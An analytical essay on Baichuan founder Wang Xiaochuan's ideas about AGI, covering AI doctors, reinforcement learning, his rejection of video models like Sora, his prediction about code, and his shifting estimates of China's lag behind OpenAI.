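# Wang Xiaochuan on what AGI means and when it will arrive

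## Who Wang Xiaochuan is and what he means by AGI

Wang Xiaochuan (王小川, born 1978) is a Chinese computer scientist and entrepreneur who founded the AI company Baichuan (百川智能) in April 2023 and still runs it. He won a gold medal at the 1996 International Olympiad in Informatics, studied computer science at Tsinghua University through the doctoral level, and started the search engine Sogou at the internet company Sohu in 2004, according to Tech Buzz China's *WANG Xiaochuan (王小川)* (2026). He became Sogou's chief executive in 2010 and listed it on the New York Stock Exchange in 2017. Tencent completed its takeover of Sogou in September 2021, and Wang stepped down the following month.

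Wang announced Baichuan on 10 April 2023, a little over four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. TMTPost (2023) reported that he aimed to build a Chinese equivalent of OpenAI and was starting with $50 million, most of it from himself and friends in the industry. Baichuan would train large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. At the time, Chinese companies compared themselves with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Baichuan's longer-term goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. In his interviews, Wang also discusses two later OpenAI models, Sora, which makes video from text and was first shown in February 2024, and o1, which reasons in steps before it answers and came out in September 2024.

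Baichuan released its first open model in June 2023 and its fourth generation, with a chat assistant, in May 2024, according to dated headlines on DoNews' *百川智能* page. It raised $300 million in October 2023 from investors including Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, and another 5 billion yuan in July 2024 at a valuation of about 20 billion yuan. In April 2025, Wang wrote to all staff that the company had pursued too many things at once and would concentrate on medicine. Baichuan released the medical model M3 in January 2026, followed in May by M4 and a family-doctor app called Baixiaoyi (百小医). By then it had cut its staff to 300 at most. In July 2026, *百川最后一位联创离职，王小川是如何掉队的*, a critical history on TMTPost's Chinese site (钛媒体), reported that the last of Wang's co-founders had left.

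### "Making people"

Wang gave his fullest account of what large models are for in September 2024, just after o1 appeared, in an interview with 腾讯新闻《潜望》 (2024), a Tencent News technology column. He said that large models amount to "making people" (造人), by which he meant digital employees. In his view, building a large model is unlike building a calculator or a car because the model has language, can think and communicate, and has learned from the knowledge and experience that earlier humans left behind.

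The first person Baichuan planned to make was a doctor, who would start in general practice and paediatrics and later move into specialist fields. The plan ended with what Wang calls the life model, a mathematical model of human life. He described this as the step from a model of intelligence to a model of life. In an undated remark that Tech Buzz China quotes, he says that people put first physics and then language into mathematical form, and that life comes next. Wang had earlier spoken of making three people. By September 2024 he still meant to build the second, a general adviser, but had put off the third, an entertainer that would invent worlds and stories, for lack of data and resources.

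Wang did not define AGI in this interview. The one time he said what would bring AGI close, he described machines that write code, run it, generate a neural network that way and perhaps merge it with the original model. He did not mention doctors there, so the interview does not show that he equated an AI doctor with AGI. His remarks support a weaker claim, that the doctor is the human role he most wants a large model to fill, and that the abilities he credits to large models in explaining this are general ones. Written as premises, in reconstructed wording, his argument is roughly as follows.

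Premise 1: A doctor needs medical knowledge, skill in questioning patients, reasoning in several steps, and the ability to communicate.

Premise 2: None of these abilities is peculiar to medicine. Each is a general ability at work on medical material.

Premise 3: A system that does a doctor's whole job well must have all of them and be able to combine them.

Conclusion: A system that does a doctor's whole job well has general intelligence, or a good part of it.

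Premise 2 has the best evidence. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight studies that compare physicians with AI, and in several of them the AI was a general-purpose model. Brodeur and colleagues, for instance, tested OpenAI's o1. On management reasoning (deciding what to do next for a patient), o1 scored 89% and the physicians scored 34%. At triage in 76 real emergency-room cases, it gave the exact or nearly exact diagnosis 67.1% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the physicians.

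健闻咨询's *每天2000多万人在豆包上“看病”，大厂们的医疗Chatbots靠什么赢？* (2026) describes a peer-reviewed June 2026 study in which specialised medical models did worse than the general models Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 at all three stages: medical knowledge, clinical judgement and simulated practice. Zhang Chao, who founded the medical AI company Zuoshou Yisheng (左手医生) in 2015 and so had little to gain from saying it, told the same publication that a model's medical skill need not come mainly from medical training, and that larger general training and stronger reasoning may matter as much. This is about what one would expect if a doctor's abilities are general ones.

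The step from Premise 3 to the conclusion is much weaker, because a company can get a model to perform like a doctor by training it specifically to do so. Baichuan built its first AI paediatrician from decades of anonymised records at Beijing Children's Hospital, with the help of 300 specialists and at a cost of over 100 million yuan, according to 经济观察报's *中国顶级儿童医院，要造100万个AI儿科医生* (2026). The more specialised training a system gets, the less its success in the clinic shows about its abilities elsewhere. This is awkward for Wang, because a general model that could do a doctor's work without being prepared for medicine would be better evidence of general intelligence than an AI doctor made by Baichuan.

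### Two other yardsticks, and two hard cases

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like Wang, OpenAI measures intelligence by jobs, but its definition covers most of the economy, while Wang's project covers one occupation. The charter also requires autonomy, which Baichuan's AI doctors do not have. Ni Xin, the president of Beijing Children's Hospital, told 经济观察报 that a doctor who gets a case wrong while using the AI is responsible, because the doctor holds the right to prescribe. This arrangement partly reflects law and hospital practice, and a system could be good enough to work alone without being allowed to. Still, an assistant whose every decision passes through a physician has not yet shown that it could do the physician's job.

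Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a different test, often called the Einstein test: give a system only what physicists knew in the years before general relativity, and see whether it arrives at the theory. Passing this test requires a discovery, but ordinary medical practice does not. Wang told 腾讯新闻《潜望》 that many medical questions have standard answers (which illness fits these symptoms, which test to order, which drug to give), so he thinks reinforcement learning suits the field. A doctor can answer all of these correctly without discovering anything. Yet in the same conversation Wang said that intelligence means getting outside the existing frame, to things the training data do not contain. By that standard, the doctor looks like too easy a target. The life model is closer to Hassabis's test, since a system that produced a working mathematics of human life would have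 discovered something that is not in any textbook.

These yardsticks may disagree about a model that passes every medical examination but cannot follow a patient over several months. Wang's measure excludes it, which seems right because following patients is a large part of what doctors do. Such a model is plausible. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* points out that a system with near-perfect marks on multiple-choice questions may still do badly on SCT-Bench, a set of 750 questions about how new and sometimes conflicting information should change a clinical judgement. In NOHARM, another test in the paper's tables, researchers gave 100 real consultation cases to 31 language models and found a potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. The models' safety correlated only moderately with their scores on existing benchmarks.

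Fewer studies have tested performance over several visits. Liévin and colleagues wrote 100 multi-visit scenarios for patient actors and compared a specially trained version of Google's Gemini with 21 primary care physicians. At the first visit, the model's overall plan was appropriate in 95% of cases, compared with 72% for the physicians. This is impressive, but these figures cover only the first visit, the physicians had to use an unfamiliar text chat, and nobody had to search a real patient's chart.

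A model that proves difficult theorems but has never treated anyone has shown only one of the doctor's four abilities, though by Hassabis's test it may have shown more than most physicians ever do. People have general intelligence without being doctors, and most mathematicians could not run a clinic. The model may still be narrow, but its lack of medical skill does not establish that. At most, the capacity to learn medicine could be a requirement for AGI, and a test of present skill does not measure that capacity. Wang comes near this point when he says that reading all the books of medical school is not enough to make a good doctor, and that a physician improves by seeing perhaps tens of thousands of patients. Whether the model would improve in the same way, given the patients, is a better question about its generality than whether it can practise today.

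### Is one profession general enough?

An obvious objection is that medicine is only one field, and a system could in principle master it but fail at the work of lawyers, engineers and teachers. Wang answers a similar objection in another undated remark in Tech Buzz China. He says medicine "is not a vertical scenario", the industry's term for a narrow specialised market, because any AI technology can be of use in it.

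If that is true, it shows that progress anywhere in AI helps medicine. It does not show that medicine demands every ability AI might have, and still less that a system which is good at medicine has them all. But Wang may not have meant the remark as a defence of a definition. He went on to say that today's AI will not drown medicine out, which is a business point about whether a better general model will make the specialised product worthless.

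Wang made the business point at greater length in his September 2024 interview. He compared some applications, such as advertising and customer-service models, to eggs that a company lays along the road. Each is finished when it ships, and when the next general model overtakes it, the company must build another. He compared medicine to a boat on rising water, because each gain in the underlying model makes the AI doctor better.

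Better general models also help Wang's competitors. Wang has since said that Doubao, ByteDance's general assistant, handles more than 20 million health consultations a day. 健闻咨询 compares this with a little over 10 million daily patient visits across all of China's hospitals. Zhang thinks general models are taking over medical question-answering, and that specialised companies must earn their money from what follows the answer, such as bookings, prescriptions and payment, or from modelling how patients' illnesses develop. If Zhang is right, Wang was right that medicine draws on general abilities, but this also makes it hard for a medical company to stay ahead.

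### What Baichuan reports about its doctors

Baichuan disputes that general models have won. In June 2026, *百川发布新一代医疗增强大模型 M4* (杨, 2026) relayed the company's claim that its M4 model scored 68.6 on HealthBench, more than 10 points ahead of GPT-5.5, and led by 15.9 points on the subset of hard cases. HealthBench is OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, in which graders check a model's replies against criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. The peer-reviewed study that favoured general models came out only weeks after M4, so its researchers had almost certainly finished testing too early to include M4, and both results can be true.

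The company also reports that M4's rate of factual hallucination, meaning invented or false statements, is 3.3%, compared with 3.8% for GPT-5.5 and 6.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, and calls this the lowest in the industry. But in January it reported 2.6% for its own earlier model, M3 Plus. Either the two figures come from different tests or the newer model hallucinates slightly more often. Either way, the half-point difference from GPT-5.5 is weak evidence that M4 hallucinates less.

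SCAN-bench, which Baichuan built with more than 150 practising physicians, is more relevant to the idea of a doctor. It follows a medical school format in which the candidate takes a history from a simulated patient over many turns. M4 scored 79.0 on first consultations and 74.7 on follow-ups, ahead of the general models in the comparison. The benchmark at least tests questioning, which Premise 1 requires and examinations leave out. But Baichuan designed both the test and the model, presumably with the same idea of a good consultation in mind. The company also reports a case that illustrates the product well, though it involves only one patient. A user with foot pain late at night went through ten rounds of questions, was told it might be acute gout, and took a summary to a hospital, where doctors confirmed the diagnosis.

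Baichuan has claimed 95% agreement between its paediatric system and expert consultations at Beijing Children's Hospital. How much this means depends on the cases, because most sick children have common illnesses, and a system could agree with the experts on nearly all of those while missing a rare, dangerous one. The hospital's own records and specialists also contributed to the training, so agreement with its experts should be expected even if the system performs poorly at other hospitals.

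The paediatric system has begun to spread. The maternal and child health hospital in Weinan, a city about 60 kilometres from Xi'an, opened an AI paediatric clinic in January 2026 and had seen 5,732 patients there by the end of May. That count doesn't show how the children fared, or how they would have fared with the same doctors and no AI. In July 2026, 第一财经's *百川智能WAIC首次展现M4专科能力* (2026) described both the paediatric system and a cancer system, a joint project with the National Cancer Center, as undergoing validation in real clinics. None of the company's figures yet covers the months of treatment and follow-up that doctors provide after a first consultation.

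### Did the idea come before the business?

In November 2025, Wang said that when Baichuan was starting out in 2023, investors preferred AGI to medicine. This account is convenient for him because it presents the company's 2025 retreat as a return to what he had wanted all along. But there is earlier evidence for it. In September 2024, while Baichuan was still competing to build general models, he told 腾讯新闻《潜望》 that the company had not dared to talk loudly about medicine the year before, because people doubted it was feasible and asked about the business model and the ethics. TMTPost's report of the launch fits this, since it mentions health care at the end of a list that starts with search.

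His interest in medicine is older than Baichuan. After leaving Sogou, he spent most of his time on mathematical models of problems in life science, and he had started a company for brain and sleep research, Five Seasons Smart Health. According to 达摩财经's *百川智能联创全员出走，王小川孤军奋战* (2026), he declared at Baichuan's founding that he would give the next twenty years to life science and medicine.

It is harder to show that Wang was connecting medicine to general intelligence so early. In the launch coverage, medicine is one of several uses for a general model. By September 2024 the doctor had become the main example of what a large model is, and start-ups across China doubted that they could afford to keep up with OpenAI. People inside Baichuan were already arguing over general models. 钛媒体, relying largely on unnamed former employees, reports that almost all the co-founders opposed the move into medicine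 and that Wang overrode them. One of them, Ru Liyun, wanted to concentrate on coding. Three of the five co-founders had left by March 2025, a month before Wang's letter to staff, so the letter looks more like the end of that dispute than its cause.

Wang's interest in life science probably came first, then the AGI company, and then the argument that making a doctor means making a general intelligence, when he needed a reason why the first two belonged together. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but his later remarks count against it. In May 2026 he told reporters that his biggest mistake had been to pursue too many lines of work at once, including general models and medicine. If making a doctor and making a general intelligence were the same work, they should not have been competing for the same money.

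## Why he thinks language models lead to AGI and video models do not

Wang had reasons beyond the doctor for favoring general models. In the same September 2024 conversation with 腾讯新闻《潜望》, he explained how he thinks machine intelligence grows and argued that a video model like Sora adds nothing to it. The text in circulation comes from 扬帆出海, a website for Chinese companies expanding abroad, which reposted excerpts that the interviewer had edited for readability. The argument is clear, but the exact wording is less reliable.

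### Learning and thinking

Wang sees language as central to intelligence and calls it the "axis" (语言中轴). People do much of their reasoning in words and have left an enormous written record of it. A model that learns to continue this record picks up knowledge and some of the reasoning. When it later works through a problem in several steps, it expresses those steps in language.

Wang describes this training as compression of the world's best text, and he thinks compression limits how intelligent a model can become. The model's intelligence stays "within the distribution" (分布内), meaning that it can handle cases like those in its data but cannot think beyond that data. To do so, it needs an environment that responds to its actions.

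Wang gives that job to reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, the model copies a teacher's worked solution. In reinforcement learning, it tries something and finds out only whether it was right. Wang compares this with raising a child. A child told "do one, two, three" learns fast without knowing why, while a child told only "right" or "wrong" has to find a method. Being told whether it was right can also give the model information that no text contained. For instance, the model could not have read anywhere whether a newly written program runs.

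He describes the two kinds of training with a line from the *Analects* of Confucius, which says that learning without thinking leaves a person confused and thinking without learning is dangerous. In his view, language models learn without thinking, since they have read everything but are muddled inside. His example of thinking without learning is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It improved by playing against itself, but it could only play Go. Wang expected the two methods to merge eventually.

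The pairing is perhaps a little too neat. The first AlphaGo learned from human games before playing against itself, so it already had both parts of Wang's recipe. His description better fits its successor AlphaZero, which used no human games. AlphaGo lacked breadth, which language supplied. Still, people closer to the work describe o1 in much the same way. Sequoia Capital's podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, which interviews three of the model's developers, introduces o1 as the most general merging so far of language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning.

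Wang also places o1 on a scale that runs from data to information, knowledge and wisdom. In his view, search engines, his former business, reached information. Language models reached knowledge because they can communicate and answer immediately, which he calls fast thinking. He saw the first rudiments of wisdom in slow thinking, or reasoning in several steps. The scale describes his ranking of these systems but is not evidence for it, since he offers no way to measure wisdom apart from the multi-step reasoning he identifies with it.

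### Why checking helps

Reinforcement learning works for hard problems, Wang says, because finding an answer is usually harder than checking one. Finding a way through a maze takes many wrong turns, but anyone can follow a finished route and see whether it hits a wall. So developers can train a model on problems they cannot solve themselves, provided there is some way to recognise a solution.

A puzzle in OpenAI's announcement of o1 is an example. The model gets the coded phrase "oyfjdnisdr rtqwainr acxz mynzbhhx" with its meaning, "Think step by step", and has to decode a longer message. The coded phrase has 30 letters and the plain one 15, so each pair of coded letters must yield one plain letter. The rule is to average the pair's positions in the alphabet. O is 15th and y is 25th, so together they give the 20th letter, t. A solver may try many rules before this one, but checking it takes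 only a few sums, and the longer message then comes out as English.

Near the start of the chain of thought that OpenAI printed for this puzzle, the model miscounts the letters in "Think step by step" as 18, but it still decodes the message. Wang says both that reinforcement learning judges only whether the model got it right and that o1's training aims at a correct process more than a correct result. Checking only the final answer cannot guarantee a correct process, because it rewards sound and lucky derivations equally. It would have passed this chain of thought despite the miscount. Good methods probably earn more reward than bad ones on average, which may be all that Wang needs, but that is a weaker claim than the one he made.

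Baichuan had tried a small version of the idea around the release of its Baichuan 3 model. Mathematics and code were the natural subjects because a machine can mark them, but Wang's team chose classical Chinese verse, reasoning that the model was already good at the humanities but weak at verse. The method needs right answers, and the lyrics of the Song dynasty (*ci*) suit it because they follow set tunes, a little over a hundred by Wang's count, each of which closely fixes the form.

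A poem to the tune *Ru meng ling* (如梦令) has 33 characters, in lines of 6, 6, 5, 6, 2, 2 and 6. Some positions require a level tone and others an oblique one, and all the lines except the third normally rhyme. A program can check all of this without interpreting the poem's meaning. In each round of training, roughly, the model writes a poem, the program scores it against the pattern, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring poems more likely. Over many rounds the model learns the form without being shown how to write any particular line. Baichuan later generalised the fixed rules into a reward model, a second model that does the scoring. Wang thought this was close to OpenAI's approach but less complete, because Baichuan's model went straight from request to poem with no chain of thought between.

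The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can be applied to the arts wherever they have rules. But nonsense with the right tones and rhymes would pass, so the experiment does not show that a program can judge a poem.

Wang also concluded from it that reinforcement learning can also activate abilities that already lie dormant in a model. He said the team had taught the model length, tone and rhyme, and it began to produce parallelism, the matching of words across paired lines, which nobody had taught it. But earlier in the interview he had listed parallelism among the things the program checked. If it did check parallelism, the model was learning what the team rewarded. He may have conflated two stages of the work, but the anecdote as he told it is poor evidence for his conclusion.

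The idea of activation has better support elsewhere, and it is hard to reconcile with Wang's claim that reinforcement learning takes a model beyond its data. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with a single attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made good answers more likely and added few new ones. The result covers models and training runs from early 2025, and longer or more varied training could produce a different one. Still, it leaves open how much of o1's gain came from outside the text and how much was already in it.

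### What he read into o1 and OpenAI

Wang disagreed with a criticism circulating at the time, which the interviewer raised, that o1 had taken one step forward and two steps back from GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous main model. He saw o1 as an upgrade of the paradigm, not a change of direction, because slow thinking grows out of fast thinking and the older language model becomes a component of the new system. He compared its release to that of GPT-3, which shook the industry even though it was much less capable than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

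Two features of o1 mattered most to him. OpenAI had stayed with language and gone further into it through the chain of thought, and the model separated thinking from answering. He believed this separation would let reasoning learned on mathematics and code carry over to other subjects. He cited GPT-3.5 as a precedent, attributing its gains in logic to training on code. He also rejected the suggestion that o1 was a specialist, calling it decent at the humanities and suddenly very strong at science. Sequoia Capital, however, acknowledged that o1 was better at mathematics than at writing essays.

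OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users and warned some who tried to extract it that they might lose their accounts. Wang called this a competitive move. Rivals had caught up with earlier models by distillation (training their own models on OpenAI's outputs), and visible reasoning would have given them better training material. OpenAI itself listed competitive advantage among its reasons, along with user experience and keeping the reasoning available for monitoring. Wang added that a company with an exclusive technique would have less need to hide it. He was right that the technique would spread. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with visible reasoning, and published its method, which relied heavily on reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

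His most speculative remark concerns November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within a week. Wang reasoned that the directors were neither stupid nor malicious, so the quarrel must have had a cause that outsiders had not seen. About a week earlier, he had heard that Noam Brown, a reinforcement learning researcher who had joined OpenAI, was telling friends about a breakthrough. He inferred that OpenAI had made an advance in reinforcement learning and that the board thought Altman was pushing it forward with too little regard for safety.

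Wang infers this from hearsay and timing, and he has at least one detail wrong, since Brown joined from Meta, not DeepMind. The technical part of his claim has held up well. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new 'o1' model thinks longer to give smarter answers* identifies Brown as a co-developer of o1 and quotes him describing it as a model trained by reinforcement learning to "think" before it responds.

Wang was probably right that there was a breakthrough, but probably wrong that it led the board to dismiss Altman. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, said that May that he had withheld information from the board and misled it, including about the company's safety processes. Safety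 therefore played some part, but the issue was Altman's candour about it. Reuters reported in 2023 that researchers had warned the board by letter about a powerful discovery, which would fit Wang's version, but a source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter.

### Why Baichuan did not follow Sora

When OpenAI showed Sora in February 2024, some of Baichuan's engineers wanted to build something similar, and Wang stopped them. He told 腾讯新闻《潜望》 that they hadn't thought through the technology or its use. In his view, intelligence advances in two stages, first through language models and then through reinforcement learning. He considered Sora a separate product that belonged to neither stage and did not make models more intelligent, and Baichuan was not pursuing the video market. He said the company had believed since its founding that multimodality (working with images, sound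 and video as well as text) was not the way to improve intelligence.

Wang's technical argument is close to circular. He says Sora fails to raise intelligence because it is neither language learning nor reinforcement learning, but this assumes the disputed point that those are the only two routes. His only independent evidence is that multimodality had not yet helped OpenAI's models much. That was a reasonable reading of 2024, though the lack of improvement could equally mean that nobody had yet found the right way to learn from video.

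OpenAI saw Sora differently. In February 2024 it called the model a foundation for systems that understand and simulate the real world, a capability it expected to be an important milestone on the way to AGI. The reasoning is that a model cannot predict the next moments of a scene well unless it has learned something about how objects behave. Sora cut video into small patches, which play the role that word fragments play in GPT, and learned to recover clean video from noise. OpenAI acknowledged that a person in a Sora video might bite a biscuit and leave no mark, and that in one clip archaeologists dig up a plastic chair that does not behave like a rigid object. By September 2025 the company thought it had made progress. *Sora 2 is here* (2025) compared the original Sora to GPT-1, because simple abilities had begun to appear in it with scale, such as object permanence, the fact that things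 continue to exist when out of view.

Wang Zhongyuan, who directs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, partly agrees with Wang Xiaochuan. He said in 凤凰网科技's *对话智源王仲远* (2026) that the institute's settled position is that "Video generation is not a world model." He uses "world model" to mean a model that predicts the next physical state, with correct physics and traceable effects of each action. A video model can generate flying pigs, and a robot that planned with such a model might try to walk up walls.

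But he makes the same objection to language models. He argues that a model that predicts words learns the world as language describes it and does not grasp the physical consequences. BAAI has acted on this view. Wang Zhongyuan told 界面新闻 in *专访智源王仲远* (2026) that it no longer researches pure language models. He does not claim that the alternative works yet. BAAI's first general world model, Physis-v0.1, has shown some promising behaviour, such as keeping a clock's time correct after someone takes it away and brings it back, but he estimates that accumulating enough data may take three to five years.

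BAAI's chairman, Huang Tiejun, is the strongest defender of the language-model method in this dispute, though not of Wang's conclusion. In an interview translated in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, he says that the path to AGI has been found, and that it is to train a Transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT, to predict the next token, or unit of data. He argues that to predict well, the model has to work out how everything that came before is related, as a reader does with the characters of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, and that all intelligence works by using the past to infer the future.

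This argument is not specific to words, and Huang concludes that images, video and robot actions can also become tokens. BAAI's Emu3 model handles text, images and video as tokens, and a version adapted for robots matched specialised models on CALVIN, a test of long sequences of manipulation tasks. Huang adds that only language data has run out, and that scaling can continue on data from the physical world.

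Huang would probably agree with Wang about Sora. Sora is a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it step by step, and Huang thinks such models produce convincing pictures without capturing the relations among the things in them. Unlike Wang, however, he objects to diffusion rather than to video itself. If Emu3 and its successors keep improving as Huang expects, Wang will have been right to pass over Sora but wrong to generalise from it to multimodal models.

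Zhu Songchun, who heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, rejects the premise that Huang and Wang share. He has long argued that models trained on masses of text imitate without understanding, and that general intelligence needs a system that can reason about causes and pursue its own tasks from little data. In a January 2025 interview, summarized in CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu*, he advised China to explore several routes at once, including models of human cognition and "small data". He also regards the emphasis on data, computing power and chips as part of an American narrative that discourages everyone else. That may be a fair point about politics, but it doesn't show whether language models work. They have kept improving since he said it, and his own route has not yet produced a system as general.

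### What became of Sora

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would shut Sora down, and did so on 26 April. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), Sora was using a great deal of computing power when OpenAI was short of it and wanted to concentrate on business products. This vindicates Wang's commercial judgement. The investment bank CICC had estimated that training Sora took in theory about ten times as much computing power as training GPT-4, because video breaks into far longer sequences than text does. A start-up of Baichuan's size could hardly have afforded to follow OpenAI into video.

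Sora's closure is much weaker evidence about intelligence. OpenAI kept the research team and assigned it to simulate the world for robotics, so it had not given up the idea that Wang rejected. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported in October 2026 that the video model might come back too.

Most of the industry's money has nonetheless gone into language models, as Wang said it should. 钛媒体's *通往AGI之路，字节要同时修两条* (September 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as focused on language, and Google as having shifted its focus away from Genie, the leading world model, and towards its Gemini language models. Tencent has released two world models but now prioritises reasoning and agents.

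ByteDance is the large exception. Its AI division gave world models the biggest budget of any model type in 2026 and aimed to match Genie 3 by the end of the year, although its head reportedly told staff that results so far were below expectations. The same article suggests that ByteDance may also be investing in world models because it has fallen behind in language models but is strong in video, which gives it a better chance of competing.

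### The prediction about code

In the interview, Wang predicted that code would become the next core ability of large models within a few years. Models would write programs to solve all kinds of problems and even to organise their own thinking. So far, he said, code had helped to train models in logic and had helped programmers write software. He expected the change to be a new paradigm after reinforcement learning.

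The main part of his prediction came true quickly. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code and OpenAI released its Codex agent, both of which read a software project, change it, run the tests and try again when something fails. By 2026 coding was one of the four priorities of ByteDance's AI division, and 钛媒体 relays, with some doubt, a report that the company had held back a new version of its Doubao model to improve its coding and tool use. Wang was not the first to have the idea, since ChatGPT could already write and run small programs to answer questions by July 2023. But he considered code more important than many people did in September 2024, when they still thought of it as one application among many.

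Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) comes closest to the broader claim. Language models propose programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best go into the next round. The system found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had used since 1969. This is also a better example than the verse is of a model going beyond what people had written, and the evaluator's scores showed when it had done so.

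Wang was less accurate about the order of events. Code has been one of the best subjects for reinforcement learning because, as he said, a machine can run a program and check whether it works. Code has not replaced reinforcement learning as a paradigm. Coding agents also fall short of the self-modifying stage that he thought would bring AGI close, since they don't change their own networks when they work on a project.

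Baichuan did not act on the forecast, even though Ru Liyun preferred coding. As a small company, it may have had good reason to avoid competing with OpenAI and Anthropic, but by Wang's own account of where intelligence was heading, coding was the more central problem.

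## How far he said China was behind OpenAI

Wang's estimates of how far China was behind OpenAI range from three years to a month or two, partly because he was estimating different things. Some estimates are about Baichuan's own models, some are about the best model from any Chinese company, and others are about how long a company needs to reproduce something OpenAI has already shown to be possible. Reproducing it can take a short time even when nobody in China is close to the next discovery.

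Chinese companies could copy quickly and still never catch up. If they need seven months to match each new American model, they stay seven months behind for as long as new models keep coming. Being "three years behind" is therefore different from needing "three years to catch up," and Wang has made both claims.

### The estimates of 2023

When he announced Baichuan on 10 April 2023, Wang told TMTPost, "I think we can catch up with ChatGPT within this year." He expected to need at least two years, and probably three, to catch up with what the article calls "ChatGPT4 and ChatGPT5". GPT-4 was then four weeks old, and GPT-5 did not exist. "We" most likely meant Baichuan, because he was introducing the company and wanted it to have the best language model in China by late 2023, but he may have been speaking for Chinese developers in general.

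The ChatGPT forecast seems to have held for the industry. Global Times' *Technical gap between China's AI large models with GPT-4 is narrowing* (2023) reports that Dou Dejing, an adjunct professor at Tsinghua, said in December that the top Chinese models had reached the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. This is one expert's judgement, given at the state newspaper's own conference, but it is more modest than some companies' claims at the time.

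It is less clear that Baichuan met the forecast. Wang had hoped to launch a model comparable to GPT-3.5 in June, but Baichuan's release that month was a small open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Its 53-billion-parameter model entered testing only on 8 August. Pandaily's *Baichuan Unveils 3rd Large Model* reported Wang's claim that the company's 13-billion-parameter model equalled Meta's LLaMA 1 in English and led Chinese models in Chinese. In September, TMTPost's *Baichuan Intelligence Claims Its Product Surpasses Meta's Llama* (2023) reported his claim that Baichuan had passed OpenAI's closed GPT models in certain applications. These claims are limited to particular languages, classes of model or uses, and don't amount to matching ChatGPT in general.

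Wang gave another estimate between these two dates, this time explicitly about China. In a June 2023 Bloomberg article, reposted on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, he said that China was "still three years behind the US" but might not need three years to catch up. Taken literally, this puts the best Chinese models of mid-2023 at about the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in mid-2020. He may also have been thinking of chips, money and people, but three years was far too long as an estimate of the gap between models. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14.

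At the other extreme, Robin Li, who founded the search company Baidu, said in October 2023 that Ernie 4.0 was "not inferior in any respect to GPT-4", as Fortune's *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023) reported. That would have meant Baidu had caught up within seven months of GPT-4's release. Li's evidence was a live demonstration in which he asked Ernie about buying property, set it mathematics problems and had it write a martial-arts novel. Because Baidu chose the tasks, the demonstration couldn't show that Ernie matched GPT-4 in every respect. Two months later, Dou still placed Chinese models below GPT-4.

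Li later made this objection himself. In a 2024 internal speech published by Longport, he said that every new model comes with a test on which it roughly matches GPT-4o, but that these results do not prove the gap with OpenAI's best models has narrowed.

### What it meant to match GPT-4

Baichuan had made this kind of comparison when it launched Baichuan 4 on 22 May 2024. According to South China Morning Post's *Chinese start-up Baichuan debuts AI assistant powered by upgraded LLM*, the model ranked above OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on SuperCLUE, a benchmark for Chinese language models. GPT-4 Turbo dated from the previous November, so the ranking, taken at face value, put Baichuan at most six months behind OpenAI.

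The ranking doesn't support a claim that strong. It measured ability in Chinese, and a model that leads in Chinese can still be weaker in English or at coding. GPT-4 Turbo was also no longer OpenAI's newest model, since GPT-4o had come out nine days earlier. Wang had already called SuperCLUE one of the relatively fair rankings in August 2023, so he did not pick it only once it favoured him.

In September 2024, four months after the launch, 腾讯新闻《潜望》 asked him whether Chinese companies had reached GPT-4's level, and he said they were approaching it. That answer is better evidence of how much the result meant, because he would presumably have said yes if he had thought Baichuan 4 matched GPT-4 in general.

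In the same conversation he gave 18 months as the time needed to match GPT-4, introducing the figure with "for instance" (比如). September 2024 was exactly 18 months after GPT-4's release. He seems to have counted the months since then rather than the time a completed catch-up took, and the figure fits poorly with his answer that Chinese companies were still approaching.

Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, used a more careful method. In June 2024 he put the gap between Chinese and American models at six months, down from a previous gap of seven to ten years, in 格隆匯's *縮短至6個月!李開復談中美大模型差距*. He based this on the LMSYS leaderboard, where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. His company's Yi-Large model ranked seventh, behind four models from OpenAI, one from Google and one from Anthropic. All six had appeared within the previous six months, and every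 older American model on the leaderboard ranked below Yi-Large.

Voters reward a pleasant style as well as ability, and Lee was ranking his own product. He also warned that the next GPT could widen the gap to a year or more. Still, his count implies that a Chinese model had passed the original GPT-4 by June 2024, about 15 months after its release. Epoch AI's maximum of 14 months gives nearly the same date, if that was the gap to GPT-4. By these dates, Wang's 18 months was a little long, unless he meant the improved versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released since.

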